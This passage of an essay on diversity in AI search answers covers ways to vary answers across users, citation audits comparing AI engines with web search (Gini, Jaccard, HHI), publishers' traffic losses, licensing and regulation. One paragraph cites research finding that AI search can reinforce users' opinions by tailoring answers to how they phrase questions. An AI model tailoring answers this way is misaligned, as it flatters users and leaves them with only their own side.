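Of the 200 specialists, 160 blame a gene, 30 a virus and 10 a toxin. A company could match those proportions exactly by giving 80% of users an answer about the gene, 15% one about the virus and 5% one about the toxin. Out of a million users, 200,000 would come away with the wrong idea of what most experts think.

A more sensible version would give everyone the same main conclusion and vary only the rest. In every 200-word answer, the first 150 words could cover the gene and how opinion divides. The last 50 would explain the case for the virus in three-quarters of answers and the case for the toxin in the others. Each user would get enough detail to understand one alternative. Out of a million users, 250,000 would learn why anyone suspects the toxin, which ten words in every answer would be too few to explain.

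Peterson offers three standards for how often an item should appear across many answers. Every item could have an equal chance, at least some chance, or a chance in proportion to a weight chosen for the task. A doctor who asks which infections might explain a patient's fever wants the common ones first, so equal chances would be a poor rule. Weights are better, but somebody has to choose them, which brings back the problem of what to count.

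Varying answers can also be unfair. If two patients with the same illness ask about the same treatment, and only one reads about a promising trial, the other misses something important. An assistant shouldn't vary drug doses, warning signs or anything else a user may need to act on. It also shouldn't choose which answer to give by guessing what the user already believes. Peterson cites work by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, who found that AI search can reinforce people's opinions by responding to clues in how they phrase a question. If an assistant tailored its answers this way, they could differ a great deal across the population while each person heard only their own side.

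People may also lose trust in an assistant that tells them one thing and their neighbour another. An assistant could reduce the confusion by saying that there are other explanations and offering to describe them.

Variety has no value when the alternatives are false. If 1% of a million answers said that vaccines cause autism, they would mislead 10,000 people and give researchers nothing useful to investigate. A company therefore has to decide which alternatives are credible before it varies its answers, and judging many answers together doesn't help it decide.

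### What a company would have to do

A company that took this view seriously would use, or at least encourage, several independent models with different training data and preferably different developers. If a second model is trained mostly on the first one's answers, its agreement adds nothing, like that of a follower of Goldman's guru. Hodel and West suggest that governments could require more openness about training data, monitor how similar models are becoming and subsidize specialized ones, much as the United States exempts credit unions from federal tax. Running several models costs more, though, and a company shouldn't send some of its users to a worse one for the sake of variety.

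Varying retrieval takes fewer resources. For a disputed question, a system could search using the terms of each serious theory, so that when asked about amyloid it also finds papers on viruses. When several sources are equally good, it could rotate among them instead of always citing the most famous.

An assistant should link to the dissenters' own papers and to the studies behind its conclusions, so that readers can use the evidence as well as the answer. Links can also send visitors to small sites, which have been losing traffic.

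Finally, the company would have to check its answers in bulk. A reviewer who reads one good answer about Alzheimer's can't tell whether the other 999 in a sample all left out the same theory.

### A thousand answers about vaccines and amyloid

If a thousand people ask whether vaccines cause autism, every answer should be no. The answers can still differ in which evidence they explain. Some might describe the Danish studies and others the Yokohama study. Users as a group would then know more of the reasons for the consensus, and no one would get a worse answer.

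Every answer about amyloid should give the majority view and say that specialists dispute the main cause of Alzheimer's. Some answers could then explain the case for tau and others the case for infections, including the Welsh study of the shingles vaccine, with links to the other theories. Two sisters who ask separately about their father's illness might learn about different theories. If they ask whether he should take lecanemab, they should get the same figures for its benefits and risks.

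## Which sources AI answers cite, compared with web search

If AI search draws on fewer sources than ordinary search, the case for judging many answers together is stronger, because millions of people would be reading material from the same few sites unless a company deliberately widened the range. If AI search draws on more sources, users have more need for answers that plainly state the expert consensus, because the search picks up more pages that nobody has checked, including some created to manufacture doubt.

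Researchers have studied this with citation audits, asking several systems the same questions and recording the sites each one links to. The results can look contradictory, partly because some figures describe a single answer and others combine thousands.

### The Gini index

Auditors usually measure citation concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one site out of many gets nearly all of them. To calculate it, list the *n* sites from least to most cited and let *x*ᵢ be the number of citations that the site in position *i* receives. Then

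G = 2 Σ *i* *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ) − (*n* + 1) / *n*.

Suppose an engine cites five sites 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 times, for a total of 20 citations. The first sum is 1×1 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×4 + 5×12 = 85, so the index is 170/100 − 6/5 = 0.5. If each site had received four citations, the index would be 0.

If the engine also cites five new sites once each, it draws on twice as many sites as before and the top site's share falls from 60% to 48%, but the Gini index is still exactly 0.5. An engine can therefore cite many more sites without its Gini index falling.

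The index also tends to rise with the number of questions. After one question, every site may have a single citation, which gives an index of 0. After a thousand questions, Wikipedia may have hundreds of citations while most sites still have one or two. Indices are therefore comparable between engines that answered the same questions, but not between audits of very different sizes.

### Fewer links per answer in 2025

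Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They put 55,936 queries to six AI engines and compared the links in their answers with the first page of Google and Bing results. Most of the queries were terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or questions about them. Another 2,281 were controversial questions.

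AI answers linked to 4.3 pages on average, while a page of search results linked to 10.3. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Yet 37% of all the sites in the audit appeared only in the AI engines' answers. Another 38% appeared in both kinds of engine, and about a quarter appeared only in Google or Bing results.

Pooling the engines explains part of this. Six AI engines with 4.3 links each produce about 26 links per question, while two search engines with 10.3 each produce about 21, so the AI engines together had more chances to include a new site. A person using one AI engine typically saw far fewer links than on a page of Google results.

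The table shows how concentrated each engine's citations were and how popular the cited sites were. The popularity figures are ranks from Tranco, a public ranking of websites in which 1 is the most popular.

| Engine | Gini index | Median popularity rank of cited sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (ordinary search) | 0.87 | 746 |
| Bing (ordinary search) | 0.89 | 2,412 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 713 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 1,362 |
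| Google AI Mode | 0.85 | 1,809 |
| Grok | 0.76 | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 0.86 | 3,912 |

All six AI engines have a lower Gini index than both search engines, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Only Gemini and Grok differ clearly from both Google and Bing, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly because those two engines cite so little. ChatGPT differs clearly from Google but not from Bing. These results are little evidence that AI engines in general spread their citations more evenly than search engines do.

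### How popular the cited sites are

Five of the six AI engines cited less popular sites than Google did, though three of the six cited more popular ones than Bing did. Whether AI search favours little-known sites therefore depends on the AI engine and on which search engine it is compared with.

Kirsten and colleagues also found a modest shift away from popular sites. In their audit, 11% of the sites in Google's ordinary results fell outside the million most popular, compared with 15% for AI Overviews and 19% for GPT-4o with optional search. But among sites within the top million, those cited by that version of GPT-4o tended to be more popular than those in Google's ordinary results, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352.

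About 27% of the sites that AI Overviews used were not in Google's first 100 results for the same query, so few people would have found them on their own.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini in December 2025 and collected any AI Overviews that appeared. The difference in how often popular sites were listed was largest for the first source, which readers are most likely to notice. That source was one of the thousand most popular sites for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. Across all listed sources, the share from these popular sites was only 1.3 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary search.

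Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use government and university sites, and more likely to use YouTube, which Google owns.

Gemini's shift away from famous sites comes partly from a Google option that lets website owners keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers without leaving Google Search. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, and all had used this option. They include *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect, which together publish a great deal of research on Alzheimer's disease. Gemini could therefore miss a paper on either side of the amyloid dispute because of a publisher's business decision, though it might still find a free copy elsewhere.

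AI engines also seem to cite pages that are easier to read. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of pages and found an average reading level of about grade 15 for those from AI engines and about grade 18 for those from search engines. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so the tendency is slight. It could still work against minority expert positions, which often appear only in technical papers, while simpler pages explain the standard view.

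### How far engines agree on sources

To compare two lists of links, auditors often use Jaccard similarity, the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources returned by ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three. Similarity here is the number of links two lists share divided by the number of different links they contain together, so two lists of nine links with three in common score 3/15, or 0.2. The average was 0.18 between ordinary results and AI Overviews, 0.16 between ordinary results and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each returned about nine sources per query, so differences in list length don't explain the low scores.

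Randomness doesn't explain the differences between systems either. Two simultaneous runs of the same queries had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini, all far higher than the similarity between systems.

Ordinary search engines also return different sources from one another, so AI has not necessarily broken up a shared set of sources. On 100 of the queries, the researchers compared Google with Bing using a different measure of overlap, which gives more weight to links near the top. The overlap was 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's results and its AI Overviews on the full set of queries. Switching from Google to Bing seems to change a person's sources at least as much as reading the AI Overview does.

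That difference used to matter little because few people used Bing. Now people divide their questions among ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, and because these engines cite different sites, the public as a whole comes across a wider range of them. Defenders of the fourth view should welcome this unplanned effect.

### Big sites and the long tail

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 sites. Wikipedia was cited most, and the top 25 sites received 24% of the citations, while 59% of the sites were cited only once.

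ChatGPT linked to the most sites, 3,964, but its citations were also the most concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. The drop from 0.85 in the earlier audit doesn't show that ChatGPT's citations became more even, because that audit used nearly 80 times as many questions.

In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, government sites received a third of the citations to the top 25 sites. The study had no search engine for comparison, so this doesn't contradict the finding that AI systems use government sites less than ordinary search does. Citing government sites isn't always an advantage on health questions, as the CDC's page on autism showed.

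### Other languages

Of all these audits, the highest source concentration was in AI overviews from the Chinese search engine Baidu. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 questions that people had typed into Bing into Chinese and submitted them to Baidu and Google. The AI overviews that appeared had a Gini index of 0.90 on Baidu and 0.50 on Google. Google's index for the original English questions was 0.46.

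One site supplied 27% of Baidu's citations, compared with 7% for the top site in Google's Chinese overviews. Baidu's most cited sites included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. Li and colleagues counted these as separate sites, and counting them as one would make Baidu's citations look even more concentrated.

Cited sources differed by language even within one company. Google's Chinese and English overviews shared only 179 of 5,341 sites. People who ask the same question in two languages may get similar answers from almost entirely different sources.

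Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, collected 160,860 citations from four Chinese assistants. They work for AI-search marketing firms, so their figures need independent checking. One site received 29% of the citations in the Doubao app, which they attribute to the app's reliance on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin. DeepSeek's top site received only about 5%. If the Doubao finding holds up, it fits with Baidu's use of its own services and Google's use of YouTube. A company has an obvious reason to favour sources it owns.

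For smaller European languages, the best evidence comes from questions about companies. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 131,514 citations in 12 languages and found that 18% of the sites received 80% of the citations. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every language except Lithuanian, where a business newspaper's site came first, but Wikipedia never received more than 6% of the citations. No single site dominates these answers. Most citations go to several thousand sites, and the rest are spread across a much larger number of rarely cited ones.

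### Do AI answers use more sources or fewer?

Studies disagree most about how many links an AI answer contains. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than half as many as on a page of search results. But Allaham and Diakopoulos counted an average of 14.7 sources in ChatGPT's answers, and Li and colleagues counted 16.7 different sites in Google's English overviews in the summer of 2026. The studies used different questions, so the higher counts may not reflect a trend, but it is no longer safe to assume that an AI answer has fewer links than a page of ten results.

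The evidence is more consistent for large numbers of answers. The sites cited vary by engine, question and run, so the total number of sites grows quickly. Most appear once or twice, while a small group appears repeatedly, so an audit can find both many sites and a high Gini index.

AI search doesn't seem to have narrowed the range of sites that reach the public, at least in English. That weakens one argument for the fourth view, though that view also concerns the range of claims. Baidu's overviews are an exception, so its users have more reason to worry about seeing a narrower range of sites.

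### Credibility

A wider range of sites helps users only if the extra sites are good. Zhang and colleagues scored the sites from −10 to 10 using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for accuracy. Bing's sites averaged 4.4 and Google's averaged 2.5. The six AI engines all scored below Bing, ranging from 2.2 for Gemini to 3.2 for AI Mode, and four of them scored slightly above Google.

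These averages are a weak guide. Wikipedia accounted for about a third of the rated citations and has a score of −0.9, so each Wikipedia citation lowers an engine's average. Links to bing.com, which scores 6.3, made up 28% of Bing's rated sites and raised its average. The ratings mostly cover news outlets and leave out sources such as a rural hospital's vaccine leaflet, so an audit that relies on them reveals very little about the quality of little-known sources.

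Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings in a narrower test, which asked what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up was known for. Sources of medium or low credibility made up 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Gemini relied more than ordinary search on Fandom, where fans write the articles, and on Grokipedia. The differences are modest, but in the direction that defenders of the consensus view would expect.

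One of their examples shows how a single bad source can determine an answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one, a joke post on Facebook, said he had won. A reader who saw several links might reasonably have thought they all supported the answer.

### Pages written by AI

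Allaham and Diakopoulos also estimated how many of the cited pages AI had written. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages they tested. The share was 28% for pages cited by Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Of the three topics, health had the highest share.

The true figure could well be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had published before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed AI-written pages among the cited sources at the same rate, about 23% of those sources were AI-written. This estimate is rough because nobody could confirm that AI had written all 105 articles.

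An AI-written page can be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were papers in the US government's archive of medical research, and their authors may only have used a model to improve their English. The audit left out ordinary search results, so we can't tell whether AI search cites more of these pages than Google's list of links includes.

Still, the finding makes the long tail of cited sites weaker evidence of varied sources, because about 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites. Suppose an assistant cites 20 small sites on Alzheimer's disease, and AI wrote five of them by restating the usual account of amyloid. An auditor would count 20 different sources, but those five add no independent evidence, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add none by repeating his views.

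### Limits of citation audits

An audit can only count the sources that a system shows, and many answers show none. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented real use. They compared sources only for the 7,439 queries, out of 11,500, where all three systems returned sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos got no citations for about one health question in nine, even with ChatGPT's web search turned on. When an assistant answers from what its model learned in training, counting links can't show which writers shaped the answer. Even when an answer includes links, the system may have read pages that it doesn't cite.

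Kirsten and colleagues found that sources also change over time. Grossman and colleagues found that the sources behind AI Overviews changed noticeably more after slight edits to the question, such as changing "what is" to "what's", than between two identical queries. An auditor who asks each question once therefore records only one of many possible lists of sources. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones in these audits, including the Gemini model that both Zhang's and Grossman's teams used.

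Many auditors collect answers through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, so their results may differ from what ordinary users see. Grossman and colleagues checked this by hand for AI Overviews and found that the results in their own browser matched the automated results as closely as two automated runs matched each other. This finding doesn't cover Gemini, which they queried through its API rather than its app. Among the Chinese assistants, Zhen and colleagues report that the app and website of the same product shared only about half their sites.

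The way citations are counted can change how sources rank. Many of Gemini's links pass through a Google redirect address, which hides the site they lead to. Żatuchin found 23,027 of these links and replaced each with its real destination. Without this step, the redirect address would have ranked first, with about four times as many citations as Wikipedia.

Marketing firms publish many of the figures, often from small samples of commercial questions. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that 85% of comparisons between AI engines found no shared links, and that two-thirds of an engine's links changed from one day to the next. Tannenbaum works for an AI-visibility company, and the study used 15 questions about AI-visibility software. The links had also been identical on the two days before the change, which might mean that the system was reusing old results. The low overlap is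 consistent with the academic audits, but the exact percentages aren't a reliable guide to how assistants treat medical questions.

The academic audits have a similar gap, because none of them was designed to test disputes among scientists. Entertainment and sport made up 44% of the queries in the largest audit, and shopping made up 13% of Grossman's. To learn whether citing little-known sources gives critics of the amyloid hypothesis more exposure, an auditor would have to ask several assistants about Alzheimer's many times and check whether the links include the critics' own papers. The auditor could also ask whether vaccines cause autism, and count how many of the little-known sites cited repeat that claim, which researchers have rejected.

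## How citations and traffic concentrate on a few sites

A citation helps a website only if it brings readers, payment or recognition. A small health news site that depends on advertising earns nothing when a user reads an assistant's summary of its article and doesn't visit the site. If the site loses enough readers, it may stop publishing, and then no rule for presenting sources can help people find its work. All four views depend on there being reviews, reports and dissenting arguments for an assistant to find, so their supporters all have reason to care about traffic.

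Some sources depend on clicks more than others. University researchers who doubt the amyloid hypothesis draw a salary whether or not anyone opens their papers. But journalists who cover such disputes, as Sharon Begley did in describing the critics' trouble getting grants, work for publications that need subscribers or advertisers. Flynn and Fischer (2026) reported in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* that falling traffic was already driving layoffs and consolidation among American digital publishers. Visits to the top US news sites fell about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, though the presidential election in November 2024 makes the fall look larger.

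### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. To apply it to citations, express each site's share as a percentage, square it and add up the results:

HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ².

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with market shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. Their index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. It would be 10,000 if one firm had the whole market and close to zero if thousands of firms had equal shares. American authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

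Squaring the shares gives large ones most of the weight. One site with 40% of the citations adds 1,600 points to the HHI, while forty sites with 1% each add 40 in total. The HHI can therefore change when the Gini index does not. The engine that cited five sites 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 times has an HHI of 4,150. If it also cites five new sites once each, its Gini index stays at 0.5 but its HHI falls to 2,736, mostly because the top site's share drops from 60% to 48%.

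### UK news answers

In October and November 2025, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Another AI model had written the questions. IPPR's summary, *Revealed* (2026), describes the range of sources as narrow and inconsistent.

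*AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the share of each tool's news links that went to its most cited outlet. The last column squares that share to get the tool's lowest possible HHI.

| Tool | Most cited outlet | Share of news links | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 |
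| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 729 |

AI Overviews would count as highly concentrated if one other outlet had 11% of the links. ChatGPT's total depends much more on how its remaining links are split among outlets.

Some of the think tank's own percentages are higher because they count answers instead of links. For example, the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC, which IPPR calls Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, appeared in about half of Google's AI Overviews but never in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. The experiment was small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 questions. Powell and Jung warn that the sources a tool cites can change overnight.

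Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the HHI for each tool from the shares of its ten most cited news brands. The comparison figures came mainly from Nielsen and Fletcher's *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* (2022), which tracked the news sites people in Britain visited in 2017 and how they got there. Direct visits were highly concentrated, while visits through search, social media and news aggregators were much less so. Citations from all four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

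Nielsen warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because most of the 2017 figures describe what people visited and the AI figures describe what tools returned when prompted. People don't visit every link they are shown, and 100 invented questions can't reproduce what millions of people ask. A fairer test would also put the same questions to ordinary Google search and count the links it returns. Audits that did this for questions of all kinds found roughly similar concentration in AI and ordinary search. Nielsen's figures are a good reason to run that test for news, but they don't show that AI has made the concentration worse.

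### News citations worldwide, and what users preferred

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed about 24,000 conversations between real users and 12 search models from March to May 2025. The models' answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 32% of those from Google's and 29% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 23% of OpenAI's news citations.

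The shares that Yang lists imply an HHI of about 800 for OpenAI's models and less than 130 for the models of each of the other two companies. All three figures are below the American threshold for moderate concentration. In the British test, The Guardian's links alone added at least 729 points to ChatGPT's HHI. The results differ partly because Yang's users came from many countries, so the data combine Spanish, Indian and Chinese outlets with American ones. Combining them lowers the index even if users in each country see only a few outlets. The British figures are therefore more useful to someone in Britain who wants to know how many news outlets an assistant draws on.

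Yang also rated the outlets. Between 90% and 96% of each company's news citations went to high-quality outlets, and at most 1.2% went to outlets whose articles were shared mainly by Republicans on Twitter.

Users didn't seem to mind which outlets an answer cited. Each user saw two answers to the same question and could pick the better one. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Users did tend to prefer longer answers. The sample may have been too small to detect a slight preference among outlets, but a company that trains its models on such ratings has little incentive to cite better outlets or a wider range of views.

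### What happens to clicks

The best evidence on clicks comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of those visits.

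Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The comparison does have a weakness, because Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of their bank will almost certainly click a result, but someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to, so some of the gap in clicks would probably exist without AI.

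Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so it may have misclassified some. It collected only the first three links in each summary and would have missed clicks on later ones. But the 1% figure doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of search, and the true figure would have to be many times higher for summaries to be a major source of visitors.

Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in the summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, so the summaries were no more concentrated on the top sites. The bigger change for small sites was that fewer people clicked on any link.

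Assistants can also reduce visits to websites by replacing searches. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares 45,386 American households' use of ordinary search before and after they adopted ChatGPT or gained access to its search feature. Google reached about the same share of households throughout, but each household could still have searched less often. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, reports a 9% drop in traditional search.

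People describe their own habits more favourably. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covered 27 countries and territories on this question, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The gap is mostly because only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, the share who said they always or often clicked through would be a little under half. The institute notes that people may overstate how often they check sources. Chatbot users were more likely than search and social media users to say they clicked to verify a story or learn about its source, and a careful small publication would want such readers.

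### Small publishers have lost the most

The main source on traffic by size of site is Chartbeat, a company that sells traffic software to publishers. Neither Pew nor the Reuters Institute measured this. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), visits from search engines fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Small publishers are defined as those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day. One that had got half its traffic from search would have lost 30% of its total traffic.

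Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost search traffic. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together supplied less than 1% of the page views that publishers got from other sites. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of all publisher traffic at 0.02%.

Overall traffic held up better, as average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal after an election year. Large publishers can make up for lost search visits through apps, newsletters and direct visits, but sites that people find only through Google lack these other sources of traffic.

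The decline has since steepened. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that visits from Google Search fell by 40% in a year, while direct visits grew. In *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, Southern (2026) reports that search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views by the autumn, but notes that a falling share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer readers. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media executives, who on average forecast a 43% fall in search visits over three years.

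None of these figures measures how much of the loss AI caused, since Google also changes its rankings and readers move to video. They also leave out the smallest sites, such as a rural hospital's vaccine leaflet with a dozen readers a month, which is far below Chartbeat's lowest category. The hospital will probably keep it online anyway, because the leaflet doesn't need to make money. The sites most at risk are those big enough to pay staff but too small to be well known.

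### The attribution gap

Some pages lose out earlier, because a system reads them but never cites them. The attribution gap is the number of relevant pages a system reads for an answer minus the number it cites.

Researchers studied nearly 14,000 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity search models, collected in March and April 2025. They compared the pages in each model's search log with the citations in its answer. About 30% of the answers cited nothing, and the logs recorded no search for roughly half of those.

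The researchers then estimated the gap for a typical question about current affairs, using

expected gap = (chance of any gap) × (average size when there is one).

Perplexity's models left relevant pages uncited 99% of the time, and Google's Gemini models did so 70% of the time. In those cases, Perplexity's models omitted about three pages on average and Gemini models a little over four, so both averaged about three uncited pages per question overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged only 0.18, but that figure may be low because its logs are incomplete. About 7% of the pages it cited weren't in the logs, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't disclose everything its models read.

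Logs can also overstate a page's influence, since a model may open a page and use nothing from it. The results for Gemini may not match what people see in Google's own products. Gemini cited nothing in 92% of these answers, while a larger audit that summer found no links in 38%.

Companies could narrow the gap. For every ten extra pages read, the best models added four or five citations and the worst added two. Results varied more between versions of one company's models than between companies, so product design seems to matter more than any technical limit. One of Perplexity's reasoning models added more than twice as many citations per extra page as another Perplexity model.

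The researchers didn't report whether the uncited pages tended to come from small sites, so nobody knows how often an assistant takes an objection from a specialist's blog and credits a newspaper that repeated it. Someone with the same logs could check whether uncited pages are less popular than cited ones.

### Licensing deals

AI companies have paid some publishers for the right to use their work. The Guardian, the outlet ChatGPT cited most in the British test, has such a deal with OpenAI. Several of the outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data had also signed deals with the company, including the *Financial Times*, Axios and *Le Monde*.

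This doesn't show that the money bought the citations. The Guardian also came first in Gemini, which its deal with OpenAI can't explain. OpenAI may also have sought deals with the outlets it expected users to want. A simpler explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT is that the BBC blocks OpenAI's software from using its pages. OpenAI told City AM that it respects that choice (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*).

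A licensing deal doesn't guarantee a publisher accurate citations either, according to a test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. In early 2025, researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites.

Licensing deals could make small publishers' position worse, because AI companies have little reason to negotiate with thousands of them one at a time. Powell and Jung recommend collective licensing, in which many publishers bargain as a group and share the payments. That could keep a small site running even if nobody clicks on its links. The benefit would depend on how the group divided the money, since payment per citation would send most of it to the outlets that assistants already cite most.

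### Publisher controls and regulators

A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect its pages with their crawlers, the programs that gather web pages. Compliance is voluntary, and several tools in the Columbia test seemed to ignore the file. When a tool complies, the publisher keeps control of its work but no longer appears in the tool's answers, as happened to the BBC with ChatGPT.

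Publishers had a harder choice with Google, because at the start of 2026 a site could not keep its pages out of AI Overviews without also hurting its position in ordinary search. In January, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring Google to separate the two. It could do this because it had given Google "strategic market status", a legal designation for especially powerful technology companies. The CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before addressing payment to publishers.

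Google responded that it was exploring such a control, and Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported on August 31, 2026 that one was rolling out worldwide. Publishers still complained of heavy losses that autumn. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says the owner of the *Daily Mail* told the CMA that click-through rates on its links had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure is the worst case from a company with an interest in the outcome, but even an average fall half as large would be serious.

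An opt-out alone will probably do little for a small site. If one of twenty gardening sites withdraws, Google can still write a summary from the other nineteen and place it above the results, so the site loses its citation and most of the clicks. Withdrawing gives a publisher bargaining power only if the summary is noticeably worse without its content. A large newspaper or the only outlet covering a small town's council might have that power.

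The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share some search data, such as queries and clicks, with rival search engines. A rival could use this data to find good sites that Google ranks too low, but could just as easily use it to copy Google's ranking.

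### Search tools for small sites

A few search tools try to help people find small sites. Kagi, a paid search engine, runs Small Web, which shows recent posts from a list of personal blogs. Marginalia, an independent search engine run by the Swedish programmer Viktor Lofgren, favours sites with plenty of text and few advertisements.

One way to build such a tool is to change PageRank, the ranking method on which Google was founded. PageRank models a reader who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to any page on the web. The more often this reader arrives at a page, the higher it ranks, so pages with many links from popular sites rank high. If the jumps lead only to a chosen list of small sites, the pages those sites link to rise instead. The rankings then depend heavily on which sites are on the list.

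An assistant could search an index like this alongside its usual one. There is little public evidence on how many readers these tools send to small sites, or on whether they improve an assistant's answers. A researcher could test the second question by giving one assistant both indexes and another only the standard one, asking them the same disputed questions, and having specialists judge whether the extra pages contain sound arguments that the standard results lack. On amyloid, the gain might be small, because the critics publish mainly in journals. On vaccines and autism, a tool that favours personal blogs would also find more people who believe that vaccines cause autism.

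## How to measure whether answers cover the range of views

Researchers have to examine the content of the answers to find out which views reach users. Counting links isn't enough, because many sites can present the same view.

Some researchers measure epistemic diversity, the range of claims, answers or explanations that a system gives its users. Others measure viewpoint coverage, the share of defensible views on a question that an answer or set of answers includes. Software can measure diversity without information about which claims are true. Measuring coverage requires a list of defensible views, so the result depends on who writes it.

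### Splitting answers into claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of diversity in AI answers. It covers 27 models and 155 topics, from democracy and nuclear weapons to the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Each model answered 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, once from memory and once with retrieved web pages. Another model then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million individual claims.

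Next, software grouped claims that meant the same thing, matching two claims only if each implied the other. Measuring sentence similarity would not be enough, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure. An automated judge checked a sample of the leftover claims and judged that about 14% belonged in an existing group. These errors make answers look somewhat more varied than they are.

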